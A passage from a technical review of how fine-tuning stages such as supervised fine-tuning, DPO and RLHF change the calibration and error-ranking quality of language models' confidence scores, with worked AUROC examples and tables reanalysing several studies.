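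Rabanser and Papernot think such swaps are rare because any two questions change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems weak, since lowering the temperature from 3 to 1 passes through every value in between. Their experiments are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of images in 100 classes, choosing a better temperature improved the calibration of three classifiers but barely changed the distance to the ideal risk-coverage curve.

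Averaging over tokens can also change how answers rank, even with only two candidates at each position. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.80 each, and another has tokens at 0.99 and 0.66. The second has the higher mean log-probability (−0.213 against −0.223). Halving the temperature reverses the ranking, with the second now at −0.118 and the first at −0.061, because the less probable token now accounts for nearly all of the second answer's uncertainty.

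Swaps like these may help or hurt, since they need not depend on which answer is wrong. Fine-tuning can lower the AUROC more systematically in at least five ways, not all of which make selective answering worse.

### Wrong answers sharpen more than right ones

Fine-tuning changes the logits by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose a model gives its right answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and its wrong answers to two others 0.7 and 0.6. Both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. If training squares the odds of the right answers but raises the odds of the wrong ones to the fourth power, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.941 for the right answers and 0.967 and 0.835 for the wrong ones. One of the four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one is now in the wrong order, so the AUROC falls to 0.75, and any threshold that accepts both right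 answers also accepts an error.

Huang and colleagues tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted the right and wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95. They calculated this probability as the exponential of the mean log-probability.

| Model | Right answers at 0.95 or more | Wrong answers at 0.95 or more | Error rate among the additional answers |
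|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 42% |

Confident errors became about 16 times as common in LLaMA and 14 times as common in Mistral, while confident correct answers increased much less. Unequal sharpening could explain this pattern, but so could an outdated threshold. Even if the answers' confidence order had stayed the same, those newly above 0.95 would be the ones that used to score just below it, and these are wrong more often than the highest-scoring answers.

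The last column, calculated from the net changes in the counts, is more informative. The LLaMA base model was well calibrated, so an error rate of 13% is about what one would expect from its next most confident answers. An outdated threshold could therefore explain most of the increase, even if the ranking is intact. Mistral's 42% is too high for that explanation, so either its ranking or its answers must have become worse. The exact figures are doubtful, because a breakdown by benchmark in the same paper has different counts and shows accuracy rising after fine-tuning instead of falling. But the breakdown shows the same contrast between the two models, with error rates of 15% for LLaMA and 34% for Mistral.

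A direct test would use only the questions that the model answers the same way before and after fine-tuning. The correctness of those answers doesn't change, so any drop in AUROC on them must come from changes in the uncertainty scores.

### Repeated samples stop disagreeing

Semantic entropy estimates the spread of a model's answers from a small number of samples. If the top answer has a probability of 0.90, ten samples are all identical 35% of the time. Halving the temperature raises the probability to 0.988, and the ten samples are then identical 88% of the time. When all ten are identical, their semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

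The table below applies this to a right answer to one question, with a probability of 0.90, and a wrong answer to another, with a probability of 0.80. The last column is the chance that discrete semantic entropy ranks the right answer as more certain, counting a tie as half.

| Temperature | Right answer | Wrong answer | All ten samples agree on both questions | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
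| unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.73 |
| halved | 0.988 | 0.941 | 48% | 0.67 |
| quartered | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 96% | 0.52 |

The exact probabilities stay in the right order, so a score that used them directly would still rank the answers correctly. Weighting the samples by their probabilities, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes, doesn't help semantic entropy when all the samples fall into one cluster, because the weights add up to one and the entropy is still zero. Rabanser and Papernot treat ties as a minor problem because the resulting loss is at most the share of questions tied at one score, but that limit still allows a large loss if the share is large.

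*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that when an aligned model answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times, all ten answers fell into one cluster on 40% of the questions. Sampling-based scores were tied across those questions, so their AUROC was necessarily 0.500. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, so the token probabilities still held a little information that the samples had lost.

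Fine-tuning seems to have changed the distribution in some less uniform way than lowering the temperature of the whole model. If it had only lowered the temperature, raising the sampling temperature would undo the damage. But at a sampling temperature of 1.5, the answers to 38% of the questions still formed a single cluster.

Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. They also took questions with confident errors and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. For 68.4% of the errors, all ten samples repeated the original answer, which they take as a sign that the errors are stable features of the model. But they had selected errors with a probability of at least 0.95, and any answer with a probability of 0.963 would repeat in all ten samples about as often. The repetition therefore mostly follows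 from the high confidence, and confident correct answers should show it too.

Measuring the share of questions with a single cluster, separately for right and wrong answers, would reveal this loss of resolution. For Qwen3 14B, Liu found that the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the instruction-tuned one. It was only 0.5% for a Llama model trained with a different recipe, Tulu 3, so not every kind of fine-tuning has this effect. The figure also depends heavily on the grouping method. The 40% comes from grouping answers by shared word pairs, while grouping them by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of the text) gives 79%. An evaluation should therefore use the same grouping method for both versions of a model. It should also compute the AUROC of a token score on the tied questions.

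### Longer answers hide the uncertain tokens

In the sotorasib example, the three tokens of "KRAS G12C" had entropies of 0.33, 0 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.33. Suppose a fine-tuned model puts the same answer in a full sentence, and the nine extra tokens each have zero entropy. The total entropy is still 1.0, but the mean falls to 0.08.

Fine-tuned models pad some answers more than others, which can change how the answers rank by mean entropy. If the model answers another question in three tokens with no padding and a total entropy of 0.3, the mean is 0.10. That answer now looks less certain than the one about sotorasib, although its total entropy is less than a third as large. If all answers had started at the same length and gained the same nine tokens, every mean would have shrunk by the same factor and the order would not have changed.

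Extra words can also make a model look less certain than it is. Huang and colleagues examined a version of Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning on chat data had lengthened its answers from about 3 tokens to about 10 when right and 13 when wrong. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13. The researchers attribute this drop to easily replaced words such as "the" and "official", which had probabilities of around 0.70 to 0.85 and pulled the average probability below the 0.95 cut-off. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.80, the fine-tuned model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Since wrong answers were longer than right ones, the extra words may affect the two groups differently and so change the ranking.

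Huang and colleagues use the entropy of the first token as a check that does not depend on length, and it fell from 3.15 to 1.98. But if an answer begins with "The target of", the first token mostly reflects how the model words its sentences. It is better to score only the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues have the model mark its final answer, then average the log-probability over the marked tokens and ignore any reasoning before them. If this score has a clearly higher AUROC than the average over the whole output, the surrounding text was obscuring the signal. Discrete semantic entropy avoids the problem because it doesn't use token probabilities.

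### The model declines the hard questions

Fine-tuning may teach a model to reply "I don't know" to some questions, and evaluations usually exclude those questions from the AUROC. The remaining questions then vary less in difficulty, which makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

The ten ranked answers from the first section (right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong) had an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose a fine-tuned model declines the last four questions and gives the same answers to the other six, with the same scores. The one remaining error ranks below three of the five right answers, so the AUROC falls to 0.60. The user still gets the same answers that a threshold at 60% coverage would have given, with the same 17% risk. The AUROC falls because the model now declines the questions behind the other three errors, which the score had ranked below most of the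 right answers.

However, the operator loses some control, because a threshold can only withhold answers that the model gives. Zhang and colleagues point out that varying the threshold on an abstention-trained model traces only the part of the risk-coverage curve below the model's own coverage. One of their models answered only about 20% of the questions in PopQA, a benchmark with many obscure entities, and no threshold could raise that figure.

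An evaluation can exaggerate the decline in ranking quality if it grades "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A model trained to use this fixed phrase will often produce it with high probability, so each refusal counts as a confident error.

The refusal rate shows whether this is happening. One can then compare the two versions fairly by computing the AUROC only on questions that both answer. In the example, it is 0.60 for both, so the apparent decline disappears. Alternatively, one can rank the refusals last and compare risk at matched coverage, which also shows whether the model declined the right questions.

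### Training corrects the errors that were easiest to catch

When a model splits its probability between a right answer and a wrong one, its confidence scores are low, and a little training may be enough to make it favor the right one. Correcting an error made with high confidence takes much more training. If fine-tuning mainly removes low-confidence errors, accuracy rises, but the remaining errors are harder to detect from confidence scores.

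Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its five wrong answers all rank below its five right ones. Fine-tuning then corrects three of the errors, leaving the other two at ranks 7 and 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| E-AURC | 0 | 0.027 |
| AURC | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Risk at 70% coverage | 29% | 14% |

AUROC and E-AURC both get worse, but selective answering improves. The risk is lower at every coverage above 50% and is still zero below that. This can happen without any score changing. If the corrected answers are at ranks 6, 8 and 9, the remaining errors stay at ranks 7 and 10. AUROC falls only because the newly correct answers at ranks 8 and 9 still rank below the error at rank 7.

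AUROC can fall much further when the model is confident in its remaining error. In the ranking from the previous example, with errors at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, suppose training corrects all but the one at rank 4. AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.33, which is worse than chance, while AURC improves from 0.189 to 0.110. This time the benefit depends on the target error rate. An operator who can accept 10% errors can now answer every question instead of only three, but one who needs fewer than 5% can still answer only the first three, because the error at rank 4 remains.

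Rabanser and Papernot note that AUROC and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve do not always move together, and Zhang and colleagues found many cases where AUROC fell but AURC improved after accuracy training. To test whether corrected errors explain a decline in AUROC, one can recompute it from the old scores and the new correctness labels. If it falls by the same amount, as it does in both examples, the change in which answers are correct is enough to explain the decline. Comparing risk before and after training at the coverage the operator needs then shows whether users are better off.

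## Comparisons of base models with their released fine-tuned versions

Developers often release both a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, so researchers can give both the same questions and compare how well confidence predicts errors. Most comparisons report only calibration, which can get worse while the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. A few include counts or AUROC values that are directly relevant to selective answering.

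### Early findings on calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, while versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem across their evaluations. This correction could work only if more confident answers were still right more often than less confident ones, so confidence still helped to pick out errors after RLHF, though perhaps less well than before.

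OpenAI published a similar comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the ECE rose from 0.007 before fine-tuning to 0.074 afterwards, so the fine-tuned model's confidence and accuracy differed by about seven percentage points on average. Later studies found much larger gaps in smaller open models.

Neither study shows which part of fine-tuning caused the degradation. To find out, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B in several ways in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. For instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, they compared two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca contains examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written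 tasks, and OpenAssistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the calibration error most. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration worsened in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are less varied. This explanation fits the earlier argument that varied targets keep probabilities away from 1, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. With LoRA, extra epochs often changed the expected calibration error by only about 0.001.

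Three epochs of RLHF on top of the Alpaca model caused no clear further increase in ECE. The researchers used LoRA for this stage too, and LoRA had already limited the damage from instruction tuning. The adapters may have changed the model too little to raise ECE, so this result does not show that RLHF is harmless.

### Coverage and risk at a threshold of 0.95

Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and fine-tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions (12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA). The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95. The fine-tuned models each gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the fine-tuned ones. Two annotators checked 500 of the fine-tuned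 models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so faulty grading explains very few of these errors.

The counts show what would happen if an operator kept a threshold of 0.95 after switching to the fine-tuned model. The Mistral 7B base model gave 2,378 right and 97 wrong answers above the threshold, out of 22,256 counted in the table, for 11.1% coverage at 3.9% risk.

| Model | Coverage | Risk | Accuracy on all questions |
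|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 24.7% | 3.9% → 24.8% | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.7% → 31.1% | 2.6% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 6.5% → 25.1% | 2.6% → 10.7% | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 7.8% → 23.9% | 3.2% → 10.5% | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.0% → 39.6% | 3.7% → 23.5% | 51.0% → 43.4% |

If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers given a probability above 0.95 would be wrong. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the fine-tuned versions do. With a fine-tuned model, the operator's users would see two to four times as many answers as with its base model, and the error rate would be three to ten times as high.

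However, these figures don't show how much ranking quality was lost, because coverage rose along with risk. A fair comparison would lower the base Mistral's threshold until it also answered 24.7% of the questions. Its risk would then be 1.8% if all the additional answers were right, and 31% if they were no better than a random sample of its answers below 0.95. The fine-tuned model's 24.8% is between these, so the counts are compatible with either a large loss of ranking quality or no loss.

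The error rate among the additional answers is 14% for Mistral Nemo, 35% for Qwen3 8B and 33% for Qwen3 14B, compared with 13% for LLaMA and 42% for Mistral 7B. An outdated threshold could therefore explain most of the change for Mistral Nemo, whose base model was as well calibrated as LLaMA's, but probably not for the Qwen models.

### Problems with the counts

All five fine-tuned models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, which is surprising for factual questions. Differences in the prompts may partly explain this. The base models' prompts included two worked examples before each question, showing that the answer should be a bare name, while the fine-tuned models' prompts had an instruction and no examples.

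The fine-tuned LLaMA would still be worse calibrated than the base model even if the whole drop in accuracy were an artefact. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Giving the fine-tuned LLaMA the base model's accuracy would therefore lower its ECE from 0.262 to about 0.165, which is nine times the base model's 0.018. The risk figures are harder to correct, because nobody knows how many of the extra errors are above the threshold.

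The tables are also inconsistent with each other. The LLaMA 3.1 8B base model has 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by benchmark and 63 in the comparison of training stages. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B has 4,133 confident right answers and 1,366 confident errors in the main comparison, but 8,973 and 1,630 in the breakdown. Those last two numbers also appear elsewhere for a version that Huang and colleagues had trained for one more epoch with DPO, so the breakdown probably describes that version instead of the released model.

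These disagreements change the results considerably. In the breakdown, the base Mistral has 26.7% coverage and 1.1% risk at the 0.95 threshold, so it would answer more than twice as many questions as in the main comparison, with fewer errors. The fine-tuned Mistral has 47.6% coverage and 15.4% risk. Still, every fine-tuned model in the breakdown makes at least ten times as many confident errors as its base model, so the increase seems reliable, although the exact risk and coverage figures are not.

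### Prompt format or weights

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which marks the user's turns and the model's own. To test whether the template alone causes the confident errors, Huang and colleagues also prompted three fine-tuned models without it.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, bare prompt | Fine-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
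| LLaMA 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but that depends on how one measures the increase. Without the template, confident errors are still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. If one instead subtracts the base model's rate of confident errors, only 51% of the increase remains without the template for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA.

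The bare prompt also differs from the base model's prompt, although the paper's main text describes them as identical. It lacks the two worked examples and the instruction to give only a name. When the prompt doesn't make the form of the answer clear, a model will probably spread its probability more widely, so the test may understate how much the weights matter. There is a further doubt about Mistral, because the 1,630 errors under the chat template again match the version with extra DPO.

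Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took six pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt for MMLU questions. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the fine-tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Changes to the weights thus account for about five sixths of the total increase.

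The template probably matters less on MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter, than on PopQA and TriviaQA, where it writes the answer itself and the template can affect how it begins and words the rest. Calibration on MMLU also got worse even though fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, got worse in all six pairs as well. It depends on both calibration and ranking, so it can't be used to tell whether the ranking changed.

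### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Since fine-tuned models give poorly calibrated probabilities, some systems let the model answer and then ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. They asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability of the word "true" as the confidence, asked for a percentage, or asked for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". With all three, the fine-tuned models were again worse calibrated than their base models.

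On such questions, the model's confidence depends on whether the chat template presents the proposed answer as the user's or the model's. The researchers inserted each of the four MMLU options as the proposed answer, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the model's. Average confidence in an option was higher when it appeared as the model's own answer, by 16 percentage points for "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

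Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one is right. The total was 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The model would not have picked most of these options, so an answer's position in the conversation is apparently enough to raise confidence. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

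Users can avoid the effect by moving the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. The benefit is less clear for selective answering than for calibration. For a large group of wrong options, the model's confidence was near zero when they came from the user but as high as 60% when they appeared as its own answers. If confidence in right options rises less than that, moving the answer should also improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, but the paper reports no AUROC. The finding doesn't apply directly to token entropy, which is measured as the model generates the answer, not when it is asked about it later.

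### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory of calibration over meanings by sampling 50 answers to each question. They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

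Base models that answered without first reasoning were well calibrated, whether they answered in phrases or full sentences and regardless of their accuracy. Many fine-tuned models, however, were overconfident. The scores do not depend on how a model words its answers, so wording cannot fully explain the overconfidence that other studies found in token probabilities.

Base models were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples because different lines of reasoning led to different results. When the fine-tuned models reasoned first, they were also underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on harder ones. A threshold chosen on one set of problems could therefore be badly wrong on another, even for the same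 model.

Calibration error can differ between datasets simply because accuracy differs. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples for every question always has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Its calibration error would be 0.1 on a dataset where it gets 90% right and 0.9 on one where it gets 10% right, although its confidence is equally useless for choosing which questions to answer on both. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that calibration error cannot exceed the error rate.

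### From the base model to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one such series, based on Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was clearly overconfident. Their theory predicts this, because the first two were trained only with the log loss.

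Huang and colleagues did a similar comparison with Tulu 3, a series based on LLaMA 3.1 8B whose developers published the training data and methods. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the output is correct. Right and wrong answers average about three tokens at every stage, so added words cannot explain the differences. The table below again uses a threshold of 0.95.

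| Stage | Confident errors | Coverage | Risk | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14.4% | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 28.4% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Each stage raised both coverage and risk. DPO added the largest number of confident errors (363, against 195 for supervised fine-tuning and 231 for reinforcement learning), which Huang and colleagues attribute to its lack of a limit on the margin. But supervised fine-tuning caused almost half of the total fall in entropy, more than either later stage. The risk after supervised fine-tuning was 8.0%, above the 5% maximum for a calibrated model at this threshold, so training with the log loss did not fully preserve calibration here. The excess was much larger after the later stages.

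The risk among the answers that each stage added above the threshold also rose, from 11% to 17% to 24%. Either an outdated threshold on its own or a ranking that got worse at each stage could cause this increase.

The series based on Mistral 7B is harder to interpret because the answers became much longer. Confident errors dropped to 13 during supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 during DPO. By then, right answers averaged 29 tokens and wrong ones 41, and about a third still reached a 64-token limit. The entropy of the first token fell further, from 1.98 to 0.70, but in such long outputs neither it nor the average probability is very informative about the answer itself.

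### Confidence inside the network

A language model processes each token in a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B). The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. Huang and colleagues used it to find where in the network confident errors arise.

The analysis covered only answers with a final probability of at least 0.95. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the two highest logits stayed close to zero up to layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. The final token ranked first and stayed there from an average of layer 28.4 for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones.

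The paper concludes that overconfidence emerges in the late layers, but the base model followed almost the same course, with averages of 27.9 and 27.2. Because the analysis selected answers that end up confident, it shows how Mistral arrives at any confident answer, right or wrong, fine-tuned or not, and does not locate the change that fine-tuning made. An appendix reports a difference that starts earlier. At layer 16, the entropy from the logit lens was 2.7 standard deviations lower in fine-tuned models than in base models.

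Huang and colleagues trained correctness probes whose results suggest that a network's activations do give some early warning of a confident error, although their paper also says there is none. The probes were simple classifiers trained on the activations for 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, all with confidence above 0.95. After ten epochs of DPO on Mistral 7B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.774 at layer 16 and 0.804 at layer 31, compared with 0.753 and 0.809 before DPO. DPO therefore seems to have left the internal information about correctness nearly intact. The table calls the pre-DPO model the base model, but it is probably the instruction-tuned version, since the true base model made only 97 confident errors in the main comparison.

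The probes can detect that an answer is wrong without identifying the right one. When the fine-tuned Mistral made a confident error on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer was among its five most probable tokens 46% of the time. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the figure was 21%, and the median rank of the correct token was 42. So in many of its confident errors on obscure subjects, the model probably lacks the relevant knowledge altogether. A low confidence score would be most useful in these cases.

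### The fall in semantic entropy's AUROC

*The Alignment Paradox* reports that semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on fine-tuned ones. If this drop held for ordinary questions, semantic entropy would be almost worthless for selecting answers from fine-tuned models. However, the paper does not state which questions or models these figures cover, and none of its tables contains the 0.78.

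The 0.51 probably refers to confident answers only. It appears in a passage about sampling new answers to questions that models had confidently answered wrong. An appendix also gives very similar values for self-consistency, a score based on how often ten samples agree. These are 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3 8B. Huang and colleagues computed them on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a probability of at least 0.95.

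A score based on disagreement between samples can hardly work on answers with a probability above 0.95. A real selective-answering system must also handle the many answers below 0.95, where the samples disagree more. If the 0.78 covers all questions and the 0.51 covers only those the model answered confidently, much of the apparent fall comes from the choice of questions.

Scores that use the token probabilities directly did better on the same confident answers:

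| Score | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Mean log-probability, as a probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |

These differences are large enough to be somewhat useful in practice, even where the fine-tuned models look certain. Among all answers above 0.95, withholding the least confident fifth lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 22.3% for Mistral and from 26.2% to 20.7% for Qwen, but most of the errors remained. A perfect ranking would have lowered the rate to about 7% and 8%, respectively.

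The main comparison also allows a rough estimate of AUROC across all questions. In the fine-tuned Mistral, 45% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones score above 0.95. If the score recorded only whether an answer was above or below this threshold, a randomly chosen right answer would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 40% of the time and tie with it 54% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.67. The full score's AUROC must be at least this high, unless the score ranks answers worse than chance on one side of the threshold. The same calculation gives 0.70 to 0.77 for the other four fine-tuned models.

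Mean log-probability therefore remains well above chance after fine-tuning, whatever happens to semantic entropy. The calculation does not show whether it was better before fine-tuning. It gives an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62 for the base models because so few of their answers are above 0.95, and their true AUROC could be much higher. The AUROC of mean log-probability on all questions would have settled this, but the paper does not report it for either version.

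### What the pairs leave open

Developers rarely disclose everything they did to turn a base model into a chat model. The extra confident errors could come from the training objective, the data, the amount of training, or people's preference for assertive responses, and a comparison of two released models measures only the combined effect.

Differences between the pairs are equally hard to explain. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B has more than twice the risk of the fine-tuned LLaMA at nearly the same coverage, but the companies used different data and methods, and the base models already differed. Huang and colleagues also didn't separate the questions where fine-tuning changed the answer from those where it didn't, so one can't tell how much of the extra risk comes from new errors and how much from higher confidence in old ones.

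Series such as Tulu 3 help because their developers published the data and the order of the stages. But each stage changes both the objective and the data, and starts from the previous stage's model. The increase in confident errors during DPO could come from the DPO loss, the preference data or more training. To separate these causes, researchers have to train their own copies of the same model and change one thing at a time.

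## Experiments that measure the same model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves know the training data and objective, so they can measure how that training changes its confidence scores. Three recent studies did this, with different results. A short round of supervised fine-tuning improved most scores on new questions from the same dataset, while longer supervised fine-tuning on several tasks improved scores in some cases and worsened them in others. Reinforcement learning on maths problems made a model more confident in both right and wrong answers and reduced the difference in confidence between them.

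### Improvement after one epoch on similar questions

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can help. They trained LLaMA 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B separately on TriviaQA, on NQ-Open (real search queries, which the model answers from memory) and on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. The paper calls the starting models "base", but all three were already instruction-tuned. Training lasted one epoch, which on TriviaQA and NQ-Open meant 2,500 questions in batches of 64, or only about 40 updates to the weights.

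For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of low-rank adapter: LoRA; DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately; and PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the dominant directions of the original weights. They also fine-tuned all the parameters once per pair. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and it agreed with a panel of five people on 99 of the 100 answers checked.

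The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, averaged over the nine pairs. Brackets show how many pairs got worse. The first three scores compare ten sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT counts how many samples support the main answer, and degree of uncertainty measures how closely the samples are connected. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer, not divided by its length.

| Score | Adapters (average of three kinds) | All parameters |
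|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | +6.0 (0) | +7.6 (0) |
| SelfCheckGPT | +6.4 (0) | +7.1 (0) |
| Degree of uncertainty | +3.9 (0) | +5.0 (0) |
| Sequence probability | +7.0 (0) | +8.4 (0) |
| Mean log-probability, as perplexity | +5.4 (0) | +6.4 (0) |
| Mean token entropy | +2.2 (4) | +3.6 (3) |
| Predictive entropy over whole answers | +1.5 (2) | +3.8 (1) |

Adapters raised AUROC most for SelfCheckGPT on SQuAD with Qwen, from 0.61 to 0.75. Accuracy changed much less, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points on SQuAD, 0.4 to 3.1 on NQ-Open and 2.6 to 6.1 on TriviaQA.

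The AUROC of mean token entropy rose on SQuAD for all three models, by 0.055 to 0.087 with adapters. On the two datasets without a passage, it rose for Mistral but fell for LLaMA and Qwen. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, mean token entropy was the best score that needs no sampling before training, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.815 for sequence probability. After full fine-tuning, it fell to 0.811, while sequence probability rose to 0.882. An operator who kept using mean token entropy would have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the signal, even though switching to sequence probability would have produced a better system than before.

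Hu and colleagues also compare the models at matched coverage. For LLaMA on NQ-Open, they set the threshold at each model's median sequence probability, so that half of its answers pass. Before fine-tuning, 65.1% of the right answers and 34.7% of the wrong ones passed. After fine-tuning with PiSSA, 72.7% of the right answers passed, and the share of wrong answers that passed fell by about five percentage points. A user of the tuned model would therefore see fewer errors in the same number of answers.

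Full fine-tuning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by more than the average adapter did in eight of the nine pairs. Only one full fine-tuning configuration was tested, so this doesn't establish that full fine-tuning is better, but it does show that the improvement doesn't depend on restricting training to small adapters.

### Uniform answers as an explanation

Fine-tuning might have helped simply by teaching the models to answer briefly. LLaMA's average answer on NQ-Open shrank from 11.9 tokens to about 5.3. To test this, Hu and colleagues left LLaMA's weights unchanged and put five or ten examples of short answers in the prompt.

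On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the examples changed the length and style of the answers, but all seven scores got worse, some slightly and others considerably. On SQuAD, every score improved. The researchers noticed that these results tracked how much answer length varied. The standard deviation of length rose from 5.0 to 9.0 tokens on NQ-Open and barely changed on TriviaQA, but fell from 4.7 to 2.4 on SQuAD. They conclude that sampling-based scores improve when answers become more uniform in form, and that on questions without a passage, only training makes answers more uniform.

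The control makes it unlikely that short answers are enough, but it supports the rest of the argument less strongly. It covers one model and three datasets, and on two of those the prompt failed to make answers more uniform, so the effect of more uniform answers there is unknown. Variation in length is also only a rough proxy for differences in form.

Making answers more uniform in length should improve the ranking by sequence probability, because differences in length add noise to it. Mean log-probability already corrects for length, so it should gain less. It did gain less in all six pairs without a passage, with an average gain of 0.047 compared with 0.084 for sequence probability. On SQuAD, however, it gained more, so noise from length cannot be the whole explanation.

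The SQuAD results also suggest that some of the improvement in token entropy as an uncertainty estimate did not require training. Adding examples to the prompt raised LLaMA's AUROC for mean token entropy from 0.638 to 0.770, while the four fine-tuned versions reached only 0.686 to 0.744. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with a poorly prompted starting model may therefore attribute to training an improvement that a better prompt would have produced.

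Results from correctness probes also suggest that training changed how well the outputs reflect uncertainty more than it changed the information about errors inside the network. With adapters, the probes' AUROC rose for LLaMA on TriviaQA, from 0.809 to between 0.850 and 0.864, but fell for all three models on NQ-Open, where the output-based scores mostly improved.

The researchers discarded questions that a model declined to answer, which may have inflated some of the gains. LLaMA declined 5.9% of the NQ-Open questions before training and at most 0.2% with adapters, so the tuned model was tested on some questions that the original model had skipped. If these were hard questions with low-confidence answers, they would have raised the AUROC. This can't explain the gains on SQuAD, where the models almost never declined.

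### Longer training on three tasks

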